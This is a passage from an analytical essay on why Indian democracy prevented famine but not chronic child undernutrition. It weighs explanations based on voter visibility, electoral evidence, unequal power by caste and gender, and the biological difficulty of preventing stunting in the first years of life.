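Some outcomes have low visibility because they are hard to observe, as malnutrition is compared with famine. Others may be easy to observe but have low visibility because they have so many causes that voters cannot tell how much the government contributed. Mani and Mukand give the example of literacy, which also depends on parents and teachers.

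In the worked example, the noise in nutrition has a variance of 10. Suppose that 1 of this comes from poor measurement and 9 from causes outside the government's control. Perfect reporting would remove the 1, but the government's effort on nutrition would rise only from 10 units to 11. If measurement stayed the same but voters could rule out two thirds of the outside causes, perhaps by comparing their state with a similar one next door, effort would rise from 10 units to about 22.

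The theory differs here from Drèze and Sen's account, in which the press and the opposition trigger government action by making people care about a harm. In Mani and Mukand's model, governments neglect any outcome that has many causes and takes a long time to appear, however well newspapers report it, unless the reports also help voters judge what the government contributed.

The two accounts overlap. Readers can learn who is responsible from a story about a feeding centre shut for three months, whereas a story about a district's stunting rate only reports a harm. Mani and Mukand also suspect that a subject's newsworthiness depends partly on its visibility. If so, editors ignore chronic undernutrition for much the same reason politicians do.

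### Rain, relief and Indian state elections

The model assumes that voters learn from what governments do. Indian elections can be used to test this because the monsoon regularly harms voters through no fault of their government. *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Besley and Burgess, 2001) found that Indian states gave out more food and relief after similar shocks where governments were more accountable to voters. That finding does not establish whether voters reward the relief.

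In *Do Voters Demand Responsive Governments?*, Cole, Healy and Werker (2012) combined the results of 21,532 state assembly contests between 1977 and 1999 with records of rainfall, harvests and state relief spending. They measured how far each district's June to September rainfall was from the best amount for crops, which is about one standard deviation above the local average. They compared each district with itself in other years, after removing nationwide swings.

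Rainfall one standard deviation further from the best amount for crops reduced the value of the harvest by about 5.4 per cent and the vote share of the state's ruling coalition by 3.25 percentage points. That is a large loss, since a quarter of the contests were won by 5.26 points or less. As a check, Cole and colleagues compared the same rainfall with the results of the previous election, which it could not have influenced, and found no relationship.

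State governments typically raised relief spending by about 19 per cent for each standard deviation by which rainfall worsened. Cole and colleagues estimate that this extra spending won back about half a percentage point of the vote, or one seventh of the share lost because of the weather. A response twice as large would have won back about a quarter of the loss.

Voters also had short memories. Bad rain in the year before an election hurt the coalition, but bad rain a year earlier had no detectable effect, and neither did the relief that followed it. Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Voter Gratitude Persists* found that Germany's governing party gained 7 points in the areas affected by the 2002 Elbe flood and kept a quarter of that gain at the next election, in 2005. *Money Isn't Everything* found that disaster aid in Brazil did little to increase trust in politicians.

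Punishing a government for the weather can be rational, because a farmer who has had a bad year often cannot tell how much of the loss came from the rain and how much from a broken canal or late seed. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) adds that a disaster gives voters new chances to learn about the people in charge, so even fully rational voters may vote differently after one. In Mani and Mukand's model, too, a government with bad luck loses some reputation. The model has more trouble explaining voters' short memory, since a clear result should count whether it is one year old or three.

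The estimate for relief is less reliable than the one for rain because governments do not hand out relief at random, and one that responds well to a drought may be better at everything else. The reward for relief remained when Cole and colleagues controlled for the state's economic growth and budget deficit. It held when they also allowed for which party led each coalition, but the penalty for bad rain shrank to about 0.6 of a point and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They had relief figures only for whole states, so they could not see which districts got the money. This matters because Tarquinio (2020), studying drought relief in three Indian states, found signs that politics had diverted some of it from where official measures showed the greatest need.

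Cole and colleagues found that bad rain hurt incumbents from the ruling coalition and helped those from the opposition, by about two points in each case. *Barking Up the Wrong Tree*, a later study, partly contradicts this. It used monthly data on rain and evaporation for 1977 to 2007 and found that voters punished only opposition incumbents, who have less access to relief money. The study covered 4,313 constituencies, according to ThePrint's *Opposition MLAs face wrath of Indian voters after natural disasters*. The two studies' periods overlap heavily, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers measured weather and whose votes they counted. Both studies find that weather affects votes, and that finding is safer than either claim about which incumbents lose votes.

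Some of the movement in votes may come from changes in who votes and who runs, rather than from voters changing their minds. Amirapu, Clots-Figueras and Rud (2022) found in *Climate Change and Political Participation* that extreme heat before Indian elections between 2009 and 2017 raised turnout and changed who stood as a candidate.

The largest gap in this evidence on famine is that the data include no famine on the scale of 1943. A state government gained half a percentage point by responding to an ordinary bad monsoon, enough to decide fewer than one seat in twenty. That seems a weak motive for the enormous relief works of Maharashtra or Rajasthan, but the penalty for letting people starve in large numbers might be many times greater, and no Indian government in those years was willing to risk it.

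### Relief and preparedness in the United States

The theory also predicts that governments will get little credit for a disaster that did not happen. American data allow a more direct test, because the federal government records disaster relief spending separately from spending on preparedness, such as flood defences.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) used these records to compare changes in the two kinds of spending with changes in each county's vote for the president's party. It covered more than 3,000 counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, and allowed for disaster damage and the party's previous result in each county. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person raised the party's vote share by about 0.77 percentage points. Preparedness spending did not raise it, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect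 as large as relief's.

Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar the US spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These are averages, and an additional project would probably prevent less damage per dollar. Even so, the federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief between 1985 and 2004, and only $195 million a year on preparedness.

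Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes this. In its national surveys, most Americans wanted more spent on prevention, even if that meant less relief or higher taxes, and preferred candidates who supported it. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports that the majority held across parties and levels of education. Gilens and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which the typical respondent gave 48 per cent of a disaster budget to preparedness. In Healy and Malhotra's data, preparedness actually received about 6 per cent.

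Survey answers have no consequences for respondents, but Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other ballot measures. They suggest that politicians get no credit for prevention because voters seldom hear about it. Survey respondents are told what each candidate has done, and ballot papers describe the measure, but voters in a presidential election seldom learn about prevention work such as a new culvert.

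This dispute is less damaging to Mani and Mukand than to Healy and Malhotra. In Mani and Mukand's model, voters' preferences don't affect how the government divides its effort, so voters can strongly support prevention and still get very little of it. Governments may also be able to make prevention visible. In the late 1990s, Project Impact gave 57 American communities grants to prepare for disasters with local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the vote for the president's party was 1.9 points more favourable in those communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways.

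Other results fit the visibility explanation less well. Voters did not reward large preparedness projects any more than small ones, nor did they reward projects that began and ended within a single presidential term. They rewarded relief only when it came as payments to individuals, even though collective relief such as clearing debris is easy to see.

In *How do voters respond to welfare vis-à-vis public good programs?*, Bardhan, Mitra and colleagues found a similar pattern in rural West Bengal. Households said they had benefited both from welfare benefits, which officials can give to one family and withhold from another, and from local public goods, which everyone shares. Only the welfare benefits won votes. These voters had noticed the public goods, so low visibility in the ordinary sense cannot be the reason. They may not have known who was responsible for the public goods, which would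 be consistent with the theory that voters reward what they can see a government do, or they may have been voting to keep benefits that a politician could take away. The second explanation is at least as plausible, and it would also mean that politicians gain little support by providing clean water and disease control.

Some evidence also suggests that reporting alone can be enough. Healy and Malhotra cite a study by Berry and Howell of American school boards, whose members lost votes when test scores fell, but only when the media had made education a prominent issue. Test scores, like children's growth, have many causes. But a school board has only one job, so voters would have had less doubt about whom to blame than they would with an Indian state government.

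### School meals and growth before the age of two

School meals, like village schools, make little news on an ordinary day, yet Tamil Nadu's politicians found that they could win votes with them. The visibility theory explains this easily. Parents know the same day whether their children got lunch, and they know that the state government provides it.

The same theory predicts that governments will put much less effort into children's growth before the age of two, which depends on the mother's health, breastfeeding, the first solid foods, infections and clean water. School meals come too late to help with most of this, since a six-year-old is already four years past that age. The stunting figures in the National Family Health Survey also cover only children under five. Girls who eat well at school may later have healthier babies, but that would take ten or fifteen years to show.

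Even a government that did everything right would have little to show in the stunting rate by the next election. A child has spent all of the first 1,000 days under a government only if the mother conceived after it took office and the child has since turned two. Three years into a term, that is true of about 5 per cent of children under five, and after five years it is true of about 45 per cent. Among the other children, the stunting rate partly reflects a previous government's work, or growth that is not yet complete.

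The theory does not explain everything about this case. India's anganwadis serve meals to children below school age, and parents can see those meals as easily as a school lunch. A cooked meal for a four-year-old is more visible than a home visit to advise the mother of an eight-month-old. A proper test would compare what states spend on these meals and visits over several elections.

Mani and Mukand's assumption that voters see results but not spending also fits school meals poorly. Parents can see the lunch that the government provides but not its effect on their children's growth. Counting a delivered lunch as a result would repair the model, but voters would then be rewarding delivery. Any fall in undernutrition would depend on whether what a government can easily hand over is what small children need.

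### Trends, and promises that voters can check

Voters may be better judges than the model implies. If they can see whether stunting is falling faster in their state than in the state next door, they don't have to explain its level. Many outside causes, such as a national rise in food prices, affect both states and so don't distort the comparison. Some evidence suggests that Indian voters can also take a longer view. Cole and colleagues cite research by Stuti Khemani, who found that voters in state elections judged politicians on economic growth over the full five-year term.

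Voters see income growth in their own wages, but they can learn the trend in stunting only from a survey. Ten years passed between the third and fourth rounds of the National Family Health Survey, so a state government could serve a full term without a new stunting figure coming out. More frequent surveys would help, especially if somebody published the states' results side by side.

Parties can also get round the problem by promising specific measures against undernutrition that voters can observe and attribute to them. If a party promises to reduce stunting, nobody will know for years whether it kept its word. If it promises an egg with every school lunch, or a fixed payment to every pregnant woman, families can tell within weeks whether the egg or the money has arrived, and the opposition can count the districts where it has not.

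This is a serious objection to any claim that democracies are bound to neglect undernutrition. But the same electoral incentive means that parties will favour whatever is easiest to promise and count. Cheap rice fits well because every household can check the price and weigh the bag. Rice protects a poor family from hunger, but it is not an adequate diet for a one-year-old.

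## Critics of unequal power: the undernourished cannot press their claims

Promising cheap rice or a daily egg is worthwhile only if families can punish a party for breaking the promise, and some critics think that most undernourished Indians cannot. They are poor, many belong to low castes or tribes, and the worst affected are infants and young mothers, who have little say even in their own homes. If these critics are right, better reporting and clearer statistics would change little, because the people who could end chronic undernutrition already know about it and lose very little by not acting.

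### What India's elite would not tolerate

Sen himself published an early version of this argument in "How Is India Doing?", a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. He used the word "elite" for a group much larger than industrialists and ministers. It included millions of civil servants, commercial farmers, teachers, office workers and small landowners, many of them poor by international standards. Most came from the upper and middle castes, and they supplied much of the leadership of every party, so an election could change the government without changing the kind of people who ran it.

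Sen did not think the powerful were indifferent to suffering, since they would not permit a major famine. But he called everyday hunger "orderly", and ending it would mainly have benefited people with less power.

Education is his most persuasive comparison. About 8 per cent of Indians in their early twenties were in higher education, against 1 per cent in China, yet only 36 per cent of Indian adults could read and write. Universities take at least as long to show results as village schools, and neither makes dramatic news, but the government still expanded the universities, which served the elite.

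Sen used Sri Lanka to answer the claim that India was too poor to do better. The two countries had similar incomes and similar amounts of food per person, but Sri Lanka had spent up to 5 per cent of its national income on food subsidies. Chronic hunger was much rarer there, and life expectancy was about 66, compared with 52 in India. Sri Lanka may have had an easier task because it is small and has a long history of mass schooling, but India could clearly have afforded similar subsidies.

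The essay says less about why famine upset the system, though the reasons are easy to infer. Labourers who lose their wages walk to the towns for food, spreading epidemics. Grain prices rise for clerks and factory workers too. Crowds may loot shops, and ministers may have to ask foreign governments for grain. A chronically undernourished family causes none of this. Its employer may get less work from weak labourers, but the gains from feeding a one-year-old properly would go to whoever hired that child as an adult.

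Famine relief is also temporary, and it can suit the powerful, as Ronald Herring and Rex Edwards argued in a 1983 study of Maharashtra's Employment Guarantee Scheme, which grew out of the drought relief of the early 1970s. Larger farmers gained from the roads and irrigation works the labourers built, and from having the labourers still in the countryside at planting time. Better rural health services, by contrast, would need permanent taxes and staff willing to live in remote villages.

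The grain system showed a similar bias in ordinary years. Drèze points out that public stocks had reached nearly 70 million tonnes by the early 2000s, while hunger was widespread. The government buys grain at guaranteed prices, which help farmers who have a surplus to sell. Down To Earth's *Death by starvation* gives an old estimate that nearly 85 per cent of subsidised grain went to urban areas, where about 30 per cent of the population lived. On those figures, the average urban resident got about thirteen times as much subsidised grain as the average rural resident.

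### Why a majority of votes has not been enough

The poor have always outnumbered this elite, so a theory of unequal power has to explain why they do not outvote it. Poor Indians vote at least as often as rich ones, which is unusual among democracies. In *Why Have Poor Democracies Not Eliminated Poverty?* (2000), the political scientist Ashutosh Varshney argued that they favour direct, quick help, such as subsidies, over policies that would raise their incomes more but take years. He also argued that they seldom vote as a single group, because caste and community divide them. A landless Dalit, from a caste once treated as untouchable, may need the same clinic as a landless labourer from a middle caste and still vote for a rival party.

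The preference for direct help fits the visibility theory equally well. Caste division is a different obstacle, because divided voters lose bargaining power even when they all know what the government has failed to do. Where caste and class largely coincide, a party can appeal to both at once. The usual example is Kerala, where the communist party drew much of its support from low-caste tenants and labourers.

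The economists Philip Keefer and Stuti Khemani argued in *Democracy, Public Expenditures, and the Poor* (2005) that voters may want better public services and know how bad the present ones are, but not believe any party that promises to improve them.

Suppose a party promises a working health centre, which would be worth 1,000 rupees a year to a family. Every party has broken this promise before, so the family gives it a one-in-ten chance of being kept and values it at 100 rupees a year. A local boss offers help getting a ration card worth 300 rupees a year, and he delivers four times out of five. His offer is worth 240 rupees a year, so he gets the family's votes. Publishing more facts about the health centre would not change this calculation, and neither would a change of government if nobody believed the opposition either. Drought relief work is easier to believe in, because governments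 have provided it many times before and labourers soon know whether they have been paid.

Drèze puts more weight on what happens between elections. About 60 per cent of adults voted in parliamentary elections when he was writing, but poverty, lack of schooling and discrimination kept most of them from taking any further part in politics. He described a "vicious circle of exclusion and elitism" in which public policy did not reflect their priorities, and this left them too poor and too badly educated to take part.

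Drèze's best illustration is the public distribution system. In north India about half the grain meant for poor households ended up on the black market, and in Bihar and Jharkhand about 80 per cent did. In the south the losses were too small to show up in the data. Drèze attributed part of the difference to people's knowledge of their rights. In Tamil Nadu even illiterate Dalit women seemed to know what the ration shop owed them and how to complain, whereas many northern villagers thought themselves lucky to get anything. That knowledge may partly be a result of the better system, since people have more reason to learn how to complain where complaining works.

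### Caste, and the rank of a young mother

If lack of power contributes to undernutrition, children from low-ranking groups should be worse nourished than other children in similar circumstances. Pandey, Rahut and Araki (2024), in *Ethnicity/caste and child anthropometric outcomes in India*, tested this with data on 110,627 children aged six months to five years from the 2019-21 National Family Health Survey. They compared social groups after allowing for wealth, the mother's education and weight, the child's birth weight, the state and several other differences.

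| Official category | Stunting | Underweight | Wasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| General castes (baseline) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Other Backward Castes | 1.16 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| Scheduled Castes (Dalits) | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.12 |
| Scheduled Tribes | 1.24 | 1.29 | 1.26 |

The figures are odds ratios. If 30 in 100 general-caste children are stunted, their odds of stunting are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.30 gives 0.56, which means about 36 in 100 otherwise similar Dalit children are stunted. The gap had hardly changed since 2015-16.

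These figures probably understate the full effect of caste, because the comparison controls for the mother's thinness and the child's low birth weight. Both may make a Dalit child small, and both may result from the family's low position. Wealth matters more than caste, however. Children in the richest fifth of households had half the odds of stunting of those in the poorest fifth. Pandey and colleagues also found a significant caste difference in stunting only among families in the middle three fifths.

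Gender has its largest effect through mothers. In a 2015 paper, the demographer Diane Coffey estimated how many Indian women were underweight just before they became pregnant. Surveys cannot identify these women in advance, so she reweighted data on women who were not pregnant to resemble those who were. Using data from 2005-06, she found that 42.2 per cent were underweight, compared with 16.5 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa, which was poorer. The Indian figure was almost seven percentage points higher than the figure for all Indian women aged 15 to 49, because Indian women have most of their children at the ages when they are thinnest. Far fewer women are underweight today, but the rate among those about to have a child may still be higher than the average for all women.

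In many rural families a young wife moves in with her husband's parents and ranks below everyone else in the house. In *Mothers' Social Status and Children's Health* (2022), Coffey, Reetika Khera and Dean Spears studied households where two brothers lived together with their wives and children. The younger brother's wife ranks lower, but both women share the same house, water supply and caste. The lower-ranking wives were no shorter than their sisters-in-law but weighed less. Their children were shorter and more likely to die in the first month of life.

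This is some of the best evidence that power affects nutrition, because most of the other factors that could explain the difference are the same for both mothers. It also shows a problem with government programs that send grain or money to households, since the person who most needs the food may have the least control over it.

Girls fare worse than boys on some measures but not others. After floods in West Bengal in 1978, Sen found severe malnutrition about 60 per cent more common among girls under five than among boys. In the 2019-21 data, girls' odds of stunting were 14 per cent lower than boys'. This does not prove equal treatment, because boys are biologically frailer in infancy. Comparing boys with girls also misses the harm done by a mother's poor nutrition, which affects both sons and daughters.

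Public services often fail to reach these mothers and infants. In earlier fieldwork, the political scientist Dan Banik found that the anganwadi programme covered towns and nearby areas far better than remote ones, where children were more likely to be severely undernourished. In *The Hungry Nation* (2016), he adds that critics fault the programme for spending little of its money and staff time on children under three.

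### Kalahandi and Purulia

Kalahandi, a drought-prone district of western Odisha (then called Orissa), is a useful test of whether publicity is enough. From 1985 it made national news for starvation deaths and for families selling their children. Currie (1993), in *Food Crisis, Administrative Response and Public Action*, drew on seven months of fieldwork there. He noted that other districts sometimes had worse problems, but the Indian public associated Kalahandi with hunger perhaps more than any other district.

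Kalahandi was not short of land or grain. Gail Omvedt, a sociologist who visited in October 1996, reported in an article on Manushi's website (2022) that the district had 0.59 hectares of cropped land per head, against 0.33 in Orissa as a whole. In 1989-90 it also grew more grain per head than either the state or the country. Local activists asked why one or two bad years still caused so much suffering.

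Banik's *Starvation and India's Democracy* (2007) compares Kalahandi with Purulia, a drought-prone district of West Bengal. He combined national, state and local data with long field visits, and examined how journalists, legislators, judges and officials dealt with drought and reports of starvation. He collected six years of newspaper reports and found alleged starvation deaths in every state. In 2003 he said he had found 300 such deaths in the Kalahandi area in six months. He still thought Sen's claim about famine held for India, because no death toll had come close to that of a famine.

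Officials usually answered these reports by attributing the deaths to another cause. *Alleged starvation deaths in Orissa* (1966) records an early example from the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament. After the national food minister denied that anyone in Orissa had starved, a member from the state replied that one of its own ministers had acknowledged nine deaths in Kalahandi from prolonged undernourishment, which the member considered no different from starvation. In a case from the late 1980s that Currie describes, a village head reported four deaths and a hospital attributed them to "other medical reasons". Frontline's *Deaths and denials* (2001) reports that a state minister that year blamed deaths in nearby Rayagada district on poisonous food.

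The minister may have been right about the poison. Villagers in the region eat wild mango kernels when other food runs short, and badly stored kernels grow a toxic fungus, according to the news site Article 14's coverage of more recent deaths. But people who eat mouldy kernels because they have no grain are also victims of hunger. Whether deaths are attributed to poison or starvation matters to officials because Orissa's Relief Code, a successor to the Famine Codes, requires the head of a district to order an inquiry when newspapers report starvation.

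Two social workers petitioned the Supreme Court about Kalahandi district in 1985, and a later inquiry for the Orissa High Court concluded that the state government had shown "complete apathy". In 1992 the High Court confirmed that people had starved and ordered compensation. It also rejected the government's claim to have lifted more than half the district's people above the poverty line.

By then a different party was in office. Currie found that the new government did little about the recommendations and used the ruling mainly to attack its predecessor. The official the court had criticised told Currie that the inquiry never interviewed him, that he was away when the report of the deaths arrived, and that large relief works were already under way. His account makes it less certain that he was at fault, but it does not explain why the new government was so slow to act.

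Publicity therefore brought Kalahandi relief works, an inquiry and a judgment, but did much less to secure lasting services. Banik (2011), in *Poverty, Inequality, and Democracy*, describes the official response to hunger in Orissa as "short-term, ad hoc, populist, and clientelistic". Part of the problem was that political parties own newspapers in many Indian states, so a government can dismiss a damaging report as propaganda. Repetition may also have made such reports less effective. Mohanty (2010), in *Postcards from the Republic of Hunger*, wrote that a national daily had reported about 50 hunger deaths in Balangir, another district of western Odisha, and that nobody had ordered even a perfunctory inquiry.

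Banik's chapter on the other district is called "Purulia's Achievement". Purulia also suffers droughts, but it never became a national symbol of hunger. West Bengal's left-wing government had given sharecroppers more secure tenancies and, from 1978, handed much local administration to elected village councils. A hungry labourer could complain to a councillor whose party needed local votes. If that is why Purulia did better, political organisation helped more than publicity did. But two districts in different states differ in many ways, and there may have been few stories of starvation in Purulia partly because few reporters worked there.

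West Bengal's record also had gaps. In parliament, the opposition politician Mamata Banerjee alleged more than 1,000 hunger deaths in the state, some of them in Purulia, according to the Lok Sabha's *Issue regarding death due to starvation*. She had an obvious interest in a high figure. Better evidence comes from Amlashol, a village where several people starved to death in the summer of 2004. *The Politics of Starvation Deaths in West Bengal* traces those deaths partly to the government's conflict with Maoist rebels. Most of the victims belonged to a stigmatised tribe with almost no political influence, and their village council was itself marginal. Elected councils gave less protection to people who had no influence in them.

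Banik attributes hunger partly to poor implementation as well as to unequal power. In an interview for the University of Oslo's *India*, he called hunger "primarily an implementation problem", and Currie found that Kalahandi's difficulties did not come directly from a lack of funds. Yet in a later University of Oslo blog post, Banik blamed "political and administrative disinterest". The two explanations are compatible if officials leave posts empty and grain unguarded mainly where nobody important will complain, but not if a determined government would also have failed. Kalahandi did not have such a government, so its case cannot show whether one would have succeeded.

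### Why the powerful protect the poor from famine

Landless labourers, many of them Dalit or tribal, are also the people most at risk in a famine. Critics who argue that these labourers have too little political power to get a clinic have to explain how they get relief works that employ millions.

One reply is that the undernourished have allies in a drought. The farmers who normally employ them have lost their crops too, and they want loans, fodder and wells. Many of these farmers belong to Sen's broad elite and know their local legislator. Townspeople want stable prices. Labourers benefit from a campaign they could not have won alone, but their allies stop campaigning once the rains return. The same reasoning would also explain why some British officials gave effective relief without facing any voters, since they feared disorder and the loss of revenue.

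Kalahandi fits this reply fairly well, because a few hundred deaths in a remote district threatened neither order nor prices elsewhere. Rajasthan in 2003 fits it less well, because the state's huge relief programme came just before an election, and a landowner's fear of unrest does not depend on when elections are held. Labourers' votes apparently mattered a good deal that summer. The critics can answer, with Keefer and Khemani, that poor people's votes can win relief wages but not a good health service. They then have to give up the simpler claim that the poor have no power.

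The reply also leaves a role for the press. If ministers prevent famine partly to protect their reputation, someone must be able to damage it. Elite interests and newspaper coverage may both have been necessary, as Sen presented them in 1982. He also expected that any Indian government would have to resign over even a fraction of the deaths in China's famine.

### Telling the three explanations apart

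The three accounts make different predictions about what would happen if only one thing changed.

| Change | If lack of news is the obstacle | If unclear responsibility is the obstacle | If lack of power is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers report chronic hunger prominently | Government acts | Little change | Little change, or brief relief |
| Voters learn which government is at fault | Some change, if the press takes it up | Government acts | Little change |
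| Affected groups gain control of budgets | Little change | Little change | Spending shifts to their needs |

Kalahandi had both news coverage and a court's finding of fault, yet the results were poor. This favours the power explanation, but Kalahandi is only one district, and voters could do little with a ruling against a government that had already left office.

India has also run something close to an experiment on who controls the budget. From the 1990s it reserved a third of village council head posts for women and, in many places, chose the villages at random. *Women as Policy Makers* (2004), by Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo, compared councils with and without a reserved post in one district of West Bengal and one of Rajasthan. Councils that had to have a woman as head invested more in drinking water, the most common complaint among women in both districts. News coverage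 and the visibility of wells should have been about the same in both groups of villages because selection was random, so they probably do not explain the difference. Clean water helps children grow, but the study did not measure their growth.

Reserved seats in state assemblies have had narrower effects. Sen complained in 1982 that Dalit politicians had, with few exceptions, done very little for other Dalits. Rohini Pande, however, found in 2003 that reserved seats did increase the resources going to Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, largely through government jobs and targeted welfare spending. Leaders from low castes do not always support food programmes, either. Banik records that when parliament was considering a national food security law in 2011, the Uttar Pradesh government of Mayawati, a Dalit leader, called it a "political stunt". Her government objected to the cost for the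 states, and an election was approaching.

The power explanation is weakest for children whose parents are not powerless. In the 2019-21 survey, nearly a quarter of children in the richest fifth of Indian households were stunted. Their families could pay for food and private doctors, and officials were more likely to listen to them. Unequal power can explain why a Dalit child is more likely to be stunted than a general-caste child from a similar home, but not why so many children in rich households are stunted too.

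## Sceptics of the political explanation: undernutrition is harder to end than famine

If nearly a quarter of the children in India's richest households are stunted, the contrast between the country's records on famine and undernutrition may have a simpler explanation than news, blame or power. Preventing famine may be much easier than ending undernutrition, regardless of who governs or how closely voters watch. On this view, India is still working on undernutrition, as most poor countries would be, and its democracy has not failed in any special way.

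Drèze and Sen accept much of this. In 1989 they called ending regular hunger "a much harder task than the eradication of famines". Paid work is most of what is needed in a famine, but ending undernutrition takes better diets, disease control, sanitation, maternal care and schooling, provided to many times as many people over decades. But they thought governments in poor countries could do it. The sceptics therefore need to show that India could not have done much better.

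### From pregnancy to the second birthday

Most of the damage to a child's growth happens in less than three years. *Exposure to open defecation can account for the Indian enigma* (Spears, 2020) gives average heights by age from the 2005-06 National Family Health Survey. Babies under six months were 0.54 standard deviations below the reference median for their age. Children aged 6 to 24 months were 1.74 below it, and those aged 25 to 59 months were 2.06 below. Each age group contains different children, but the shortfall seems to begin before birth, grow quickly until about the second birthday and then change little.

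| Stage | What often goes wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Before and during pregnancy | The mother is thin or anaemic and gains too little weight | More food and rest for young wives, iron tablets, later marriage |
| Birth to six months | The baby is born small, or gets water and animal milk instead of breast milk | Good care at birth, help with breastfeeding |
| Six months to two years | The child eats mostly cereal and has repeated infections | Richer foods, advice on feeding, vaccines, clean water, toilets |

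The last stage, which starts at six months, is the most demanding. Breast milk alone is no longer enough, but a baby's stomach is small, so someone has to offer rich food several times a day. At the same age, babies start to crawl and put dirty things in their mouths. Germs from faeces can inflame the gut so that it absorbs less food. This condition, called environmental enteric dysfunction, can slow growth even in a child without diarrhoea.

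A simple calculation shows why one good programme may achieve little. Suppose a child grows normally only if five things go right: the mother eats well, breastfeeding goes well, the solid food is good enough, infections are rare, and the family gets treatment in time. If each goes right for 80 per cent of children, independently of the others, all five go right for only 33 per cent. A government that perfected one of the five would raise that to 41 per cent. Real growth is not all or nothing, and the same families tend to have several of these problems at once, so the real odds are better. Famine relief depends on fewer things, since a labourer on a relief site can buy grain on the day he gets his wage.

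### One worker for the whole chain

India has had a programme for most of these stages since 1975, the Integrated Child Development Services (ICDS). *Trends in underweight, stunting, and wasting prevalence and inequality among children* (Karlsson, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the programme as providing education, food and health care for mothers and children. The ICDS now runs about 1.4 million anganwadis, usually with one worker and one helper each. The worker teaches the pre-school class, weighs the children, visits pregnant women and new mothers, helps the nurse on vaccination days, fills in the registers and makes sure that everyone gets their food.

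The cooked meal is for children aged three to six. Younger children get food to take home, which the rest of the family may eat, so the programme is weakest at the age when growth falters most. A World Bank team led by Michele Gragnolati criticised the programme for this in 2005. The team also found that ICDS put too much effort into handing out food and too little into advice on feeding and hygiene, and that coverage was poor in several of the states with the most undernutrition.

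Advice on feeding children matters because poverty is not the only reason they eat poorly. Far more young Indian children lack an adequate diet than live in poor households. A family may be able to afford an egg or lentils but still think a one-year-old should eat only soft rice.

*Association of Child Growth Failure Indicators With Household Sanitation Practices in India* (Jain, Pradhan and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual complaints about India's nutrition programmes: poor targeting, stolen supplies, inadequate buildings, corruption and late payments. Down To Earth argued in June 2026 that better execution could matter more than bigger budgets.

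The best evidence on ICDS suggests that budgets matter too. Alejandro Ganimian, Karthik Muralidharan and Christopher Walters ran a large randomised trial in Tamil Nadu, in which some anganwadis got an extra half-time worker to teach the pre-school class. This freed the existing worker for health and nutrition. After 18 months, children at those centres had learned more, and fewer were stunted or severely malnourished. The sceptics are right that one overworked woman cannot do everything in the table above, but a government that wanted better results could have hired a second. The researchers found that the benefits would far exceed the cost. Tamil Nadu is one of India's better-run states, however, and an extra worker might achieve less in Bihar.

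### Sanitation and height

Indian children are shorter on average than children in sub-Saharan Africa, although their families are richer. Spears thinks open defecation could explain this. The danger to a child depends on how many people nearby defecate in the open. In his data, 63 per cent of the households around the average Indian child did so, against 32 per cent for the average African child. India also had about 599 people per square kilometre, compared with 74 in the African countries. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 377 people defecating in the open per square kilometre in India and 23 in Africa, a sixteenfold difference.

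Spears sorted the children in both samples into eleven groups by exposure. He then gave more weight to the less exposed Indian children, so that the Indian sample had the same mix of exposure as the African one. This reweighting raised the average height of the Indian sample by 0.21 standard deviations, more than the gap of 0.15 between the two regions. For a four-year-old boy, 0.21 standard deviations is a little under one centimetre.

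The method assumes that nothing else about cleaner places makes children taller. The result held up well when Spears also matched the samples on wealth, family size, the mother's literacy and other characteristics, but cleaner villages may have better clinics or more equal marriages too. Even if he is right, sanitation would explain only a small part of the larger problem, because the height gap between Indian and African children is at most a tenth of the gap between Indian children and healthy ones.

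Randomised trials give a better test of cause. In the largest ones, in Bangladesh, Kenya and Zimbabwe, researchers gave families in randomly chosen areas improved latrines, chlorine for drinking water, soap and handwashing stations, food supplements for their young children, or some combination of these. *The implications of three major new trials* (Cumming, Arnold and colleagues, 2019), a joint statement whose signatories include Spears, concluded that the water, sanitation and handwashing measures did not make children taller in any of the three countries, while food supplements with feeding advice made them modestly taller. In Kenya, according to *Effects of water quality, sanitation, handwashing, and nutritional interventions on diarrhoea*, growth improved only in the groups that received nutrition support.

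These results have two main possible explanations. *Independent and combined effects of improved water, sanitation, and hygiene*, the report on the Zimbabwean trial, allows that the theory could be wrong, because swallowing fewer germs may not heal the gut, or a healthier gut may not make a child taller. Or the measures may not have made the children's surroundings clean enough. The latrines went only to the compounds where the enrolled babies lived, so most of the neighbours carried on as before. In Kenya none of the measures reduced the faecal bacteria on children's hands. The trials are therefore strong evidence against cheap kits for single households, but provide much less evidence about cleaning up a whole village.

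Indian governments have tried to improve sanitation across whole villages, with mixed results. *The Effect of India's Total Sanitation Campaign on Defecation Behaviors* (Patil, Arnold and colleagues, 2014) tested a national campaign in rural Madhya Pradesh. Toilet use rose by 19 percentage points but open defecation fell by only 10, and diarrhoea was as common in villages with the campaign as in those without it, according to *Updating the assumptions on the impact of household water, sanitation and hygiene*.

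Caste is one reason new toilets go unused. Somebody eventually has to empty a latrine pit, and many rural Indians regard that as degrading work that only Dalits should do. Spears found this a better explanation than poverty, since open defecation is rarer in many poorer countries.

*The dirty business of eliminating open defecation* (Cameron, Gertler and colleagues, 2022) combined the Madhya Pradesh trial with similar ones in Indonesia and Mali. It found that children were about 0.3 standard deviations taller once between half and three quarters of a village's households had a toilet, with no further gain above that level. Coverage in the Indian villages started at 13 per cent, so the campaign probably left many of them below the threshold.

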